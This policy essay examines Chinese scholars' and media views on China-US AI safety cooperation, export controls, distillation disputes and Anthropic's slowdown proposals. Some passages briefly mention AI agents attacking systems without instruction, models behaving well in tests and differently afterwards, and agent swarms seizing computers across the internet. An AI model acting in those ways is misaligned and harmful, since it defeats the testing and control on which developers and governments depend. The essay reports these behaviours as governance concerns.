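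Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean, is less sure that today's leaders in AI will stay ahead. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting on existential risk, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, where the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi also spoke. The transcript published by Xue's institute, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), quotes him as saying that disruptive innovation could bring companies from other countries to the front within years. An agreement between two governments would then leave out some important developers. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, insists in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", a club of two that runs the world. He describes cooperation as a responsibility that comes with capability.

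The fifth reason has less to do with AI than with overall relations between the two countries. Sun hopes joint work on problems such as disaster forecasting and infectious disease would modestly improve them. CGAIG, the Fudan centre where Cai is deputy director, judged that the May summit mattered for AI because it helped sustain dialogue and build a shared understanding of bottom lines. The centre did not expect immediate breakthroughs.

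Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, AI Safety in China reports. Her published reflections on the conference concern wider diplomacy. According to China Policy's summary, *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, she sees an opening for China to help stabilise relations between major powers, though she thinks competition remains at the core of Washington's strategy in Asia.

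These two aims can conflict. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, wanted to protect safety work from disputes between governments. But if diplomats use AI talks to improve the relationship, they give themselves a reason to suspend the talks when the relationship worsens. Xiao also says that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence to make progress, while those who want talks to steady the relationship expect them to produce that confidence. Small steps could make some progress and build some confidence, which may be why Xiao starts with contact points.

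### Qi Haotian's framework: which dangers invite cooperation

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), a paper for Chinese academic readers, Qi (2025) gives a reason to doubt what advocates often suggest, that the gravest dangers offer the best chances for cooperation. Qi sorts relations between countries over AI by two properties of the risk involved.

The first is the level of risk (风险水平), meaning how much harm an application could do. Qi leaves out probability because it overlaps with the second property, identifiability (风险可识别度), the chance that people can detect a particular risk. Engineers can often find a coding error or a data leak by testing. They have more trouble with risks that emerge over years, under new conditions, or when a system interacts with other systems.

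Whether countries cooperate depends partly on how easily they can identify a risk. When both can see a danger clearly, they can form the same expectation of it even if they don't trust each other, but otherwise they tend to suspect each other's intentions. The level of risk affects how strongly they cooperate or distance themselves from each other. Together, the two factors produce four types of relationship.

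| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Regulatory control (监管防控), or cooperation to prevent harm. Example: AI and the use of nuclear weapons | Joint development (协同发展), or cooperation for mutual gain. Example: digital factories |
| **Hard to identify** | Race and confrontation (竞赛对抗). Example: autonomous weapons | Cautious separation (谨慎隔离). Example: the electricity that AI uses |

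China and the United States compete over military AI, but both can see what might happen if AI were involved in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. They therefore have an incentive to keep talking and to agree on limits, as Xi and Biden did in Lima in 2024, and they can do so without liking each other or developing anything together.

Digital factories are an easier case. Chinese and German partners have shared technical standards and good practice for using machine learning on production lines, for example to predict breakdowns. The data aren't very sensitive, and a failure does limited damage, so companies can pursue the commercial gains.

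A malfunction in an autonomous weapon could start or widen a conflict, and neither side can reliably predict how the other's systems will behave in battle, so each strengthens its own forces. Qi expects competition in this area and cites American efforts to gain a military lead through AI.

AI's electricity use is a slower-moving problem. It could strain energy supplies, but it does not directly threaten national security, and its long-term effects are uncertain. Countries mostly act separately and have little motive to build computing infrastructure together.

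Rivals may move from racing each other to controlling a hidden risk if better tools make it visible. Countries can also disagree about how serious a risk is. In 2020 the European Union's top court struck down an agreement on data transfers with the United States, and Qi attributes this partly to Europeans taking data protection more seriously than Americans.

Qi chose these cases because they were typical of each type, so they illustrate the framework but do little to test it. The nuclear case is also more complicated than it appears in the table. Qi points out in the 2026 CISS collection that AI can enter strategic decisions at many points in a large system of people and machines, long before anyone moves to launch a weapon. Those uses are much harder to identify, and by Qi's own reasoning they should encourage rivalry.

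Qi doesn't discuss the risk that a frontier model escapes its developers' control. The potential harm is very high, and the risk is hard to detect, especially if a model can behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Qi's framework associates that combination with race and confrontation. Warning each other that the danger is enormous may therefore do little to bring the governments together, but better tests could help by letting both see the danger. This is a stronger reason to exchange testing methods than the advocates usually give.

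### What to discuss, and in what order

Sun and Qi disagree most clearly about military AI. Sun would build on the statement that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. He would have China and the United States persuade Britain, France, Russia and eventually a United Nations forum to adopt the principle, and perhaps extend it to other strategic weapons. Experts would also break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate deployment and decision steps, and look for the specific risks at each one. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that the governments should also consider AI's benefits there, so they would have to agree on where to draw red lines. For now, Sun advises against rushing into substantive military dialogue.

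Qi is less patient, and wants the two countries to consider treating military AI as a core subject of their security dialogue, on a par with nuclear weapons. The proposals in the CISS collection include regular military channels, codes of conduct and perhaps, one day, limited sharing of testing practices. Sun is cautious because the two militaries have little trust in each other, while Qi sees urgency in the damage a mistake could do. By the framework's criteria, Sun has the better starting point, because a rule about launching nuclear weapons is easier to understand than one covering AI throughout a military.

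Xiao thinks civilian subjects such as the protection of children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest place to show goodwill. Sun adds inequality and the use of AI against climate change. Cai's list of shared risks includes fraud and cyberattacks but leaves out employment. Neither government needs the other's help to retrain its workers, and officials could discuss jobs amicably for years without reducing any of the dangers that made the talks seem urgent. Fraud is a better topic because criminals work across borders and police need evidence from abroad.

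Disinformation is a difficult subject for the two countries to cooperate on. One of Dong's proposals is for each country to put more official records online, so that AI models have reliable sources for questions about subjects such as Taiwan. That might improve some answers, but Washington could see it as a way to get Beijing's account of Taiwan into American chatbots.

Advocates also differ over how soon to raise loss of control. Xue has become one of the most direct, calling it the most concerning category of risk in a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology. He said people must avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. The CICIR essay also treats loss of control as a central danger. Xiao puts misuse first and the malfunction of advanced systems second, while Sun lists loss of control alongside chatbots' factual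 errors. Xiao and Sun do not necessarily think the danger is small, and may be judging what governments can agree on first.

Some preparatory work has begun. CISS (2026) reports that its February round of talks with Brookings tried to clarify what "loss of control" means. Three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, raised the subject in Shanghai and Beijing in April. They write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that the trip convinced them there was a basis for structured dialogue. They had travelled to argue for such dialogue, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat.

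The order of topics has changed a good deal since the first government talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. In January of that year, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua published an agenda for the talks in a Chinese magazine. In the article, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, they say the idea that AI will wipe out humanity has "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism". They still wanted the two governments to respond to public concern about it.

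| Subject | Wang and Zhu, January 2024 | Advocates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A public worry that major countries should answer | A serious danger in its own right, especially for Xue and CICIR |
| Nuclear weapons | Arms control agreement unlikely soon | Sun would build on the Lima statement |
| Accidents | Crisis communication about military AI | Contact points for civilian and military incidents |
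| Common ground | A shared text of principles | Shared terms, testing methods and incident reports |
| Civilian problems | Privacy, inequality, crime and terrorism | Jobs, children, fraud and deepfakes |
| Export controls | A subject for the talks | A threat to the talks |

Wang and Zhu were too pessimistic about one point. In 2023 Washington dropped a line on human control of nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI, and they took this as a sign of how hard such discussions were. Ten months after their article appeared, Xi and Biden affirmed the principle of human control. Wang and Zhu may still be right about arms control, which would require inspections, unlike a one-sentence statement.

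Wang and Zhu hoped that the governments could discuss the misuse of export controls as one of several civilian problems. By 2026 Xiao was asking for something smaller, that governments avoid imposing new restrictions just before a meeting. She seems to have accepted that these talks won't settle the chip dispute.

### The conditions they attach

Cai states the main condition most firmly, writing that China will not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment, technology review or compliance that the United States designs alone. She attaches three principles to any cooperation.

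Cai puts reciprocity first. She would let the two countries exchange methods for testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and use shared terminology and compatible formats for test results. But she opposes treating one country's test results as an international standard, or letting safety checks become "intrusive audits" of training data, core engineering details or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour).

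Her second principle is that cooperation should have boundaries. The governments could discuss cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, loss of control and nuclear command, but shouldn't use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people. The third is openness, which for Cai means that developing countries help make the rules and share the benefits.

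The ban on auditing weights has little effect when a Chinese company publishes its model's weights, because American testers can download and examine them without asking anyone. Chinese testers can't do the same with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Cai's condition matters mainly for models that Chinese companies haven't released, and for the data and methods behind them. Those are also what an inspector would most need to see to find out whether a developer was hiding a dangerous capability.

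Xiao's conditions concern the atmosphere around the talks and apply to both governments. She wants a pause in new sanctions before meetings, and she wants politicians to stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a contest. She also wants scientists to be able to meet online or in third countries without harming their employers or their chances of getting a visa. Xue, too, told the audience on Capitol Hill that it is inaccurate to describe the two countries as being in a race.

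Xue's expectations of the United States seem to depend on where he is speaking, or perhaps they fell over the summer. In Washington he proposed that the two countries develop safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols together, and help poorer countries to use AI. Three months later he told the *People's Daily* that the danger was serious, but that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present, which made China's leadership more important.

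### Why believe a rival's promise?

Even if all these conditions were met, the weakest step in the argument would remain. Two governments can fear the same disaster and each prefer that the other make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. The shared danger gives them a reason to promise to hold back a dangerous capability, but each would still be tempted to break that promise, since doing so might give it an advantage over the other.

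Cai, an advocate of dialogue, observes that if each country seeks safety through technological superiority, both may end up less secure. Qi, another advocate, goes further in the CISS collection, arguing that recognising common risks is not enough to stop a cycle of suspicion. In an ordinary security dilemma, two states that only want to be safe frighten each other by arming. Qi thinks AI is worse because China and the United States also each want to use it to shift the balance in their own favour, and so could "win the race but lose security".

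Earlier arms control agreements give limited grounds for optimism about AI. Lu and Cai explain that those agreements depended on each side being able to see what the other had and judge what it intended. Governments keep their military AI secret, and much of it consists of algorithms and data that outsiders can't observe. The same technology can also have both civilian and military uses. Sun concedes that verification problems and a lack of trust make openness about nuclear systems difficult. Cai's refusal of intrusive audits makes verification harder still, though Washington also seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into its laboratories.

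The case for dialogue is much stronger for proposals that don't require trust, because each country can check the results itself. A Chinese laboratory can try an American testing method on its own models and see whether it finds anything. Either country can check whether its software reads the other's labels on AI-generated images.

Accident reports require a little more trust. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone is very weak evidence. Qi's standard message is more credible because the receiver can check the time, the affected sector and other details against its own records. A government that lied would also risk being ignored if it later had a real accident. These are reasons to take a report seriously, but they wouldn't be enough to establish during a crisis that it was true.

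Warnings about software flaws may be more awkward. Xiao wants the two countries to notify each other of vulnerabilities in AI systems, but a warning reveals what flaws the sender can find, and the receiver may take it as an accusation. For example, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao's essay lists the episode as evidence of growing distrust.

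Promises of restraint are the hardest to believe, and they matter most for preventing loss of control. If Xue is right that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human engineers, each government would want to know that the other's laboratories were preventing it too. Xue did not explain, on Capitol Hill or in the *People's Daily*, how either government could verify this.

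## The view that American safety talk serves containment

Some Chinese writers think Washington talks about security partly to justify containment (遏制), a policy of holding back China's rise. If they are right, an agreement on mutual restraint could harm China even if each government could verify that the other was keeping it, because the United States would still be ahead after both had slowed down.

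People who hold this view point to what American officials and companies do. Washington cites security when it limits what China can buy, and the limits also protect the American lead. Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most insistently about AI, also asks for tighter limits on China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that the measures he wanted would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

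The critics can also cite Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who met He Lifeng for the September talks. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, reports that in July Bessent called China surpassing the United States in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. That ranking gives him a reason to reject any safety measure that would let China catch up.

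ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who sees an obvious question for Beijing. If Washington wants help with the safety of frontier models while restricting the computing power China needs to build them, what would the cooperation look like?

The argument is easier to make in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". American officials usually justify chip controls on national security grounds, while Amodei warns about AI safety, and an English reader can treat these as separate subjects. Critics accuse Washington of over-securitisation (泛安全化), or labelling ordinary trade and technology a security threat to justify restrictions. A reader who accepts that charge about chips may soon apply it to warnings about runaway AI.

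### Chips: from single companies to a whole industry

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who argues for limited cooperation, traces the controls through three administrations in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news and commentary site Guancha.cn. During Trump's first term, officials acted against particular companies, most famously Huawei. The Biden administration then tried to limit China's whole process of building frontier AI. It restricted chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), more machines and software tools. Biden's officials described their policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict rules for a few technologies. Cai objects that the range of restricted technologies kept growing.

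Trump's second administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, as a research team at the think tank CICIR recognised early. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system for controlling the worldwide spread of AI technology, two days before it was due to take effect. Because the department issued new guidance on chips at the same time, CICIR (2025) concluded that containment had entered its "Trump 2.0 era" rather than eased. As CICIR quotes it, one item in the guidance treated the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of American export rules.

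CICIR summed up the strategy with a pun on a Chinese saying about household budgets, "open up sources of income and reduce spending" (开源节流). In CICIR's version, Washington would open up the source (开源) of American technology and cut off the flow (截流) of Chinese technology, until the rest of the world used AI without China. The published English translation renders 开源 as "open source", which wrongly suggests that CICIR meant published code.

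The team also predicted that export controls on China would only tighten, which proved partly right. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules permitted, to approved Chinese customers. A government that cared only about holding China back would probably not have allowed this. But the restrictions did spread to AI models in 2026, so Chinese writers had reason to expect more of them.

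American officials often give military reasons for their controls. In March 2025 they added 80 companies to the export control list, more than 50 of them based in China, saying the companies wanted know-how in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) mentions this explanation but attributes the controls to Washington's unwillingness to let China lead. The same chips can train a chatbot or help to design a weapon, so the list could serve both to limit China's military and to keep China from leading, and the article offers no way to tell which purpose mattered more.

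### The order that cut off foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. It protested that Fable had stronger safeguards than any earlier model, and that other companies' models could already do what worried the government.

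In the *China Daily* opinion piece *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) write that Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality. They compare the order to Cold War tactics and call such controls "both naive and futile". *Science and Technology Daily* calls the restriction temporary and a case of "America First".

That phrase fits the order better than "containment" does. The order shut out British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, and Anthropic already restricted users from China, which the same newspaper complains about. America's allies therefore lost more from the order than China did. The order also hurt Anthropic, which had been asking for tighter limits on China, so it is hard to see the company and the government as partners in a single plan.

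In April Anthropic had itself withheld an earlier version of Mythos from the public, for fear of misuse. It gave access to about 40 organisations, and in June to about 150, including NATO. Li, of CICIR, calls the arrangement an "exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of frontier technology.

In this case, the safety measure itself excludes China. Anyone who wants to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals has to decide whom to trust with it, and an American company is unlikely to trust a Chinese ministry. The organisations on the list can repair their software before others know about the flaws, so China would be at a disadvantage even if Anthropic had thought only about criminals.

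### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to copy their abilities. Anthropic called the attempted copying a national security risk and said it showed why chip controls were necessary. On 22 April a US House committee advanced three export control bills, one aimed at "model theft", and the next day the White House issued a memorandum against what it called industrial-scale distillation. This chronology comes from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

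The most detailed official charge came in September, in a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI sent millions of requests to American models from late 2024 onwards, often through resellers that disguised where the requests came from. The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

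The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale, the evasion involved and the breach of American companies' terms of use. They also say openly that the practice threatens "U.S. technological leadership". A Chinese critic can cite that statement as an official admission that these measures protect a lead.

According to ABC News, China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In that reply, the ministry defended the technique but did not explain the disguised accounts.

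The Fudan chronology accuses the Americans of double standards. It points out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained well-known models on material derived from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. It also cites the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers noticed. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published Kimi for others to use, whereas the American companies forbid the use that the agencies describe.

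The Fudan researchers' best evidence concerns the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. According to press reports the researchers cite, three of these companies were using the forum in April 2026 to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. The companies may have had good reason to defend themselves, but Chinese scientists invited by an American safety organisation can now fairly ask how else it might use what it learns.

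### How Chinese writers read the proposals to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, on the condition that leading laboratories in several countries stop together and are able to check on one another. In practice, this meant that both American and Chinese developers had to take part.

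The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan replied on 17 June with a long analysis of Anthropic's motives. Three days before the report, the company had filed confidentially to go public, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the report, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The center notes that evidence of danger is also evidence of technical skill, which investors like. It adds that Anthropic reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive cyber operations while the company was calling for global restraint.

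Their practical objections to a pause would apply even if Anthropic had no shares to sell and its proposal were sincere. Training a model in a private data centre is easier to hide than a missile silo, and Anthropic had conceded that verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control. Thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement, and companies would release several new generations of models before diplomats finished negotiating.

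Much of the argument about motives comes from Americans. The authors quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on "fear-based marketing", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser who thinks Anthropic wants rules that would suppress cheaper open models. In September, Global Times similarly cited the BBC, *The Atlantic* and an American investor. Distrust of Anthropic is therefore not limited to Chinese nationalists, though Altman competes with the company and Sacks has long quarrelled with it.

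The Fudan analysis unfairly treats Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department as more brand-building. Anthropic refused to let the department drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and labelled it a supply chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars. If Anthropic's actions are put down to commercial motives whether they make or lose money, the company could do nothing to show that it meant what it said. The analysis is right, though, that the bans mainly protect Americans and leave many foreign military uses untouched.

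Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a different plan on 12 September. Two developments had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, in the Hugging Face incident that Xiao Qian also uses as an example. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
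2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. This partly answers the complaint from Fudan that the company had expressed only a vague willingness to take part.

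The critics have read Amodei correctly on China. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". ABC News quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and reports that he wants to keep the limits on chips and chipmaking machines. He had combined safety measures with such limits before. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, on an essay from January 2026, lists chip controls on China, safety research and transparency rules among his proposals. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile American commentary, reports that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

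Chinese replies appeared within two days. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but said that all parties should work together on AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back.

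The two positions are more compatible than Xiang acknowledges. A country with a long lead can slow down without losing it and bargain with its rival from a strong position. For Beijing, that is worse than a contradiction, because the United States would be inviting China to negotiate when China had the least to bargain with.

Yet Amodei's plan was not American policy. The next day, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in the British magazine UnHerd, made the opposite criticism, that the plan would help China. Chinese commentators who read Amodei's essay as a statement of Washington's real intentions credit the company with more influence over the government than it had that year.

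### Are the warnings sincere?

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) thinks Chinese analysts often misjudge American motives because they look for them in balance sheets and opinion polls. In Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese acquaintance with years of experience around AI. She said that Amodei believes in liberal democracy and expects AI to bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The acquaintance could hardly believe that this was his whole motive.

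If Zhang is right, the critics are wrong about Amodei's motive but still have reason to worry. A businessman who only wanted fewer competitors might settle for a commercial deal, but someone who sincerely believes that a Chinese lead endangers the world will keep asking for export controls after his company has all the customers it needs.

The angriest Chinese response that Zhang describes came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote on a personal blog on 13 September that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely, and Chinese business media covered it sympathetically. Commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism.

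Liu takes AI's abilities and risks seriously. He expects it to match him within a year at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and he fears that a few companies will keep the best systems for themselves. He feels unable to stop because other companies would carry on without him. Amodei also worries about a race that nobody can leave on their own. They disagree about who should own powerful AI, and Liu wants to give it away.

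An earlier rebuttal by an unnamed engineer was calmer. It answered an essay that Amodei wrote in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the rebuttal as *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer concedes that DeepSeek did not invent a revolutionary design and that chip controls could delay Chinese teams, but expects AI to spread in the long run as energy technology and cloud computing did, with no country able to monopolise it or shut another out.

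This argument is hard to reconcile with the containment view, because if the controls are bound to fail, China has less to fear from them and from talking to the government that imposes them. Global Times nevertheless claims in its 2025 commentary both that the controls are a serious act of aggression and that they backfire by making China more self-reliant. Cai is more careful in her Guancha interview, saying that pressure might eventually strengthen Chinese AI, but only after higher costs and a long period of substitution, and that a poor response could make the gap permanent.

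### Three claims that writers run together

The containment view combines three claims: that American controls are hostile to China, that American warnings about AI are insincere, and that China should therefore refuse to talk. Someone can believe any of them without the others, and the main Chinese texts differ in which they make.

| Text | On American controls | On warnings | On talking |
|---|---|---|---|
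| Engineer's rebuttal in Geopolitechs, on Amodei's 2025 essay | They delay China but can't decide the outcome | Does not discuss AI risk | Does not discuss talks |
| Global Times, March 2025 | Hostile and self-defeating | Attacks warnings about China | Wants global collaboration on AI |
| CICIR, May 2025 | Hostile and bound to tighten | Concentrates on export rules | CICIR researchers backed cooperation a year later |
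| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, June 2026 | Part of a wider rivalry | Finds commercial motives behind Anthropic's | Doubts that a pause led by companies could work |
| People’s Daily Online (2026), June | Hostile | Attacks warnings about China, accepts that AI has risks | Wants cooperation with the United States |
| Science and Technology Daily, July 2026 | Hostile | Attacks warnings about China | Wants the two countries to manage risks jointly |
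| Global Times, September 2026 | Hostile | Finds commercial motives, but quotes an expert who takes long-term risks seriously | Wants major AI powers to cooperate |

Nearly all these writers make the first claim. On the second, most of them are disputing something narrower than it seems. The "China AI threat" they mock is the idea that Chinese AI endangers Americans. When Science and Technology Daily objects to a congressman who cast China as the "supervillain" of global AI, it isn't denying that AI could escape human control. The texts that do question Anthropic's sincerity don't say the danger is invented either. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that companies gain from making AI seem "mysterious" and dangerous, but warned in the same interview that people should take its long-term risks seriously.

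None of the seven texts makes the third claim. Even the "supervillain" article, after a page of complaints about American export rules and military AI, ends by saying both countries have a duty to manage the risks together. Guancha described American opinion as close to "panic" over Chinese models, but it also asked Cai where the two countries could cooperate and printed a long answer.

This is weak evidence about Chinese opinion as a whole. Most of the seven come from state media or established institutions, and several are in English. The four from June 2026 or later appeared after Xi had agreed to a new dialogue, when a writer in a Party newspaper had little reason to oppose it. Nationalist bloggers may well go further. The online comments Zhang collected show fury at American companies, but people who loathe Anthropic could still support a hotline between the two governments.

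### Critics of Washington who want to talk to it

Many of the people who accuse the United States of containment also argue for dialogue. In a 2025 article in Chinese, Cai and Wang Biye, a Fudan master's student, described American technology policy as increasingly "war-like" (战争化) and compared its methods to traditional strategies of war, such as wearing an opponent down or denying it resources. A year later Cai told Guancha that the most urgent task was to stop AI from causing a military miscalculation. She also wanted common tests for whether AI agents depart from human goals, and a shared understanding that nobody should use AI to attack hospitals or power grids.

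CICIR has taken both positions too. The team that declared the "Trump 2.0 era" of containment belonged to the institute's centre for technology and cybersecurity. Li Yan, whom People’s Daily Online names as that centre's director, said in June 2026 that Americans were stretching the idea of national security to justify containment. In the same article Li called for the two countries to deepen their cooperation on AI. (The Li Yan who wrote about the "exclusive AI club" that month has a different title at CICIR, so these may be two people.)

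Lu Chuanying of Tongji University told People's Daily Online that American lobbyists were smearing Chinese AI to promote "decoupling". Yet in their 2025 article on Trump's AI policy, Lu and Cai see plenty of room to cooperate on safety and on stopping the spread of AI weapons. Xiao Qian told Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's competitive advantage. Ten days earlier, she had published an essay on building AI safety despite mutual distrust. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published its attack on the distillation charges on 20 May 2026. Five days later, it praised the summit in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

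Some of these scholars may criticise Washington to protect themselves at home before they recommend talking to it. The two positions are also consistent, because hostile governments need ways to prevent accidents more than friendly ones do. The United States was openly containing the Soviet Union when the two agreed on the hotline in 1963. Chinese writers who now call American policy "containment" are borrowing the word from a rivalry in which the governments did talk. Whether the chip controls have stopped the talks in practice is a separate question, which depends on the record of the meetings.

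### A warning can be useful and true

An obvious reply to the second claim is that a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. Anthropic's share sale is a good reason to check its evidence carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether AI agents will attack computers by themselves.

Some of that evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic. The Hugging Face incident happened at a competitor, and Xiao, who doubts Amodei's motives, regards it as a real failure. On 14 September, the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, TC260 released the framework that warns of recursive self-improvement, the first of the two dangers in Amodei's essay. China's standards experts evidently have their own reasons to worry about it, whether or not they trust Amodei.

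Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This prediction can be checked against events, and Chinese laboratories can measure how close their own models are to such abilities. Beijing would learn more from those measurements than from further study of when Anthropic filed its papers.

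A Chinese official could agree with Amodei about the danger and still object to slowing down while China is behind, with fewer chips and no promise of more. Cai demands reciprocity to address this problem, but equal treatment is hard to define when the two sides start from different positions. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, the United States would keep its lead. If both stopped at the same level of capability, Chinese developers could catch up, which neither Amodei nor Trump wants.

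## The view that development is the greatest security

Even a fair slowdown looks risky to an official who thinks falling behind is the greatest danger. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a government adviser on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao spoke days after the heads of the two companies had again expressed unease about the speed of AI progress. Chinese leaders have said similar things since 1992, at first about the economy as a whole. The wording has changed several times, and most versions are less absolute than Gao's.

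### From Deng's "hard truth" to AI

Deng Xiaoping, who had retired but was still China's most powerful politician, toured the south in early 1992 and said that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). The Soviet Union had collapsed a few weeks earlier. Deng was arguing against Party conservatives who feared that market reforms would bring back capitalism. He warned that if China grew more slowly than its neighbours, ordinary people would notice and there would be trouble. Deng already saw growth as a way to keep the Party in power, although the slogan doesn't mention *anquan*.

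Xi connected development and security at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai on 21 May 2014. For most Asian countries, he said, "development is the greatest security" (发展就是最大安全) and the "master key" (总钥匙) to the region's security problems. In the same passage he asked for development and security to have equal weight (发展和安全并重), the phrase he applied to AI in Shanghai twelve years later. Quoting only the line about the greatest security makes Xi sound more single-minded than he was. He was also speaking of a region with many poor countries, where poverty plausibly feeds violence. Sun Yeqing, a professor at the Shanghai Party School, extends the "master key" claim to the security problems of the whole world in *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, a study of Xi's views on security.

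The Party then settled on a more careful formula, "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The verb 统筹 means to plan several things as a whole, so the formula leaves open which should give way when the two conflict. Jie Dalei of Peking University, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, treats 29 October 2020 as the important date, when the Central Committee made the formula part of the guiding thought for the next five-year plan. Jie describes mutual support as only one of three possible relationships between development and security. Rebecca Arcesati, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, calls the relationship "at once reinforcing and competing".

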